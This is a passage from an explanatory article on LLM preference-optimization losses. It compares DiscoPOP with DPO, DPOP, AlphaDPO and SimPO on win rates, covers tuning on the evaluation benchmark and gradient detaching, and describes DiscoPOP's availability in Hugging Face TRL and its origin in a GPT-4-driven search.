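| SimPO | 44.0 | 73.1 |
| AlphaDPO | 41.5 | 74.9 |
| DPOP | 46.4 | 78.2 |

AlphaDPO is level with DPO on one model and eight points ahead on the other, so a result from a single model would again have been misleading. But DPO has a higher raw win rate than SimPO and AlphaDPO on both models, because its answers were longer.

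Sun tried different strengths and shapes for DPOP's penalty and kept the settings that scored best on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark used for the final comparison. This weakens the evidence for DPOP's lead, and DiscoPOP's results have the same problem.

DPOP keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on a third answer, the one the reference model would give to the prompt. The penalty applies only to pairs where the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, and in the best version it grows with the size of that error. DPOP therefore adds pressure on misranked pairs, whereas DiscoPOP gives them less relative weight than DPO does. Both papers report better scores than DPO. The two methods have never been compared, and each paper may be right about its own set-up, but together the results make it hard to believe that there is one correct way to weight pairs.

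Like DiscoPOP, DPOP and AlphaDPO modify the loss with a quantity that depends on the policy, but they treat that quantity as a constant when calculating the gradient. Doing the same for DiscoPOP's modulation weight would take one added word, `detach`, and would remove the loss's backward push. Sun explains that detaching the weights prevents training from optimizing the weights themselves.

The lack of outside tests may be due as much to timing as to the loss itself. Lambert says that work on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as work on reinforcement learning did in 2025. DiscoPOP appeared in mid-2024, when researchers had many other variants to try, and a year later much of the attention had gone elsewhere.

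### Availability and use

DiscoPOP is more accessible than most losses that researchers propose, because it comes with Hugging Face's TRL library. This removes most of the work of testing it independently.

DiscoPOP is one of at least a dozen losses a user can choose, and the default is still the logistic loss of DPO. A third-party copy of the Hugging Face documentation describes DiscoPOP as a "log-ratio modulated loss discovered by LLMs", which explains its origin but not why a user would choose it. The entries for some other losses are more practical. For example, `robust` is for preference data with noisy labels, and the user can set how often the labels are likely to be wrong. Someone who hopes DiscoPOP's dip will catch mislabeled pairs would do better to start with `robust`, which was designed for that purpose.

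The loss's inclusion in TRL is evidence that somebody thought it worth implementing, but not that many people train with it. The downloadable DiscoPOP model is Sakana AI's own. Someone reposted it on Ollama, which shows interest in running that model rather than in training new ones with the loss.

The search that produced DiscoPOP has had more visible influence than the loss itself. Sakana AI presented DiscoPOP under the name "LLM²", as a step towards language models that improve how language models are trained, and Alfano and colleagues also discuss it as an example of automated discovery. Both groups are interested in how GPT-4 found a loss by writing code, and they could develop that idea without training a model with DiscoPOP.
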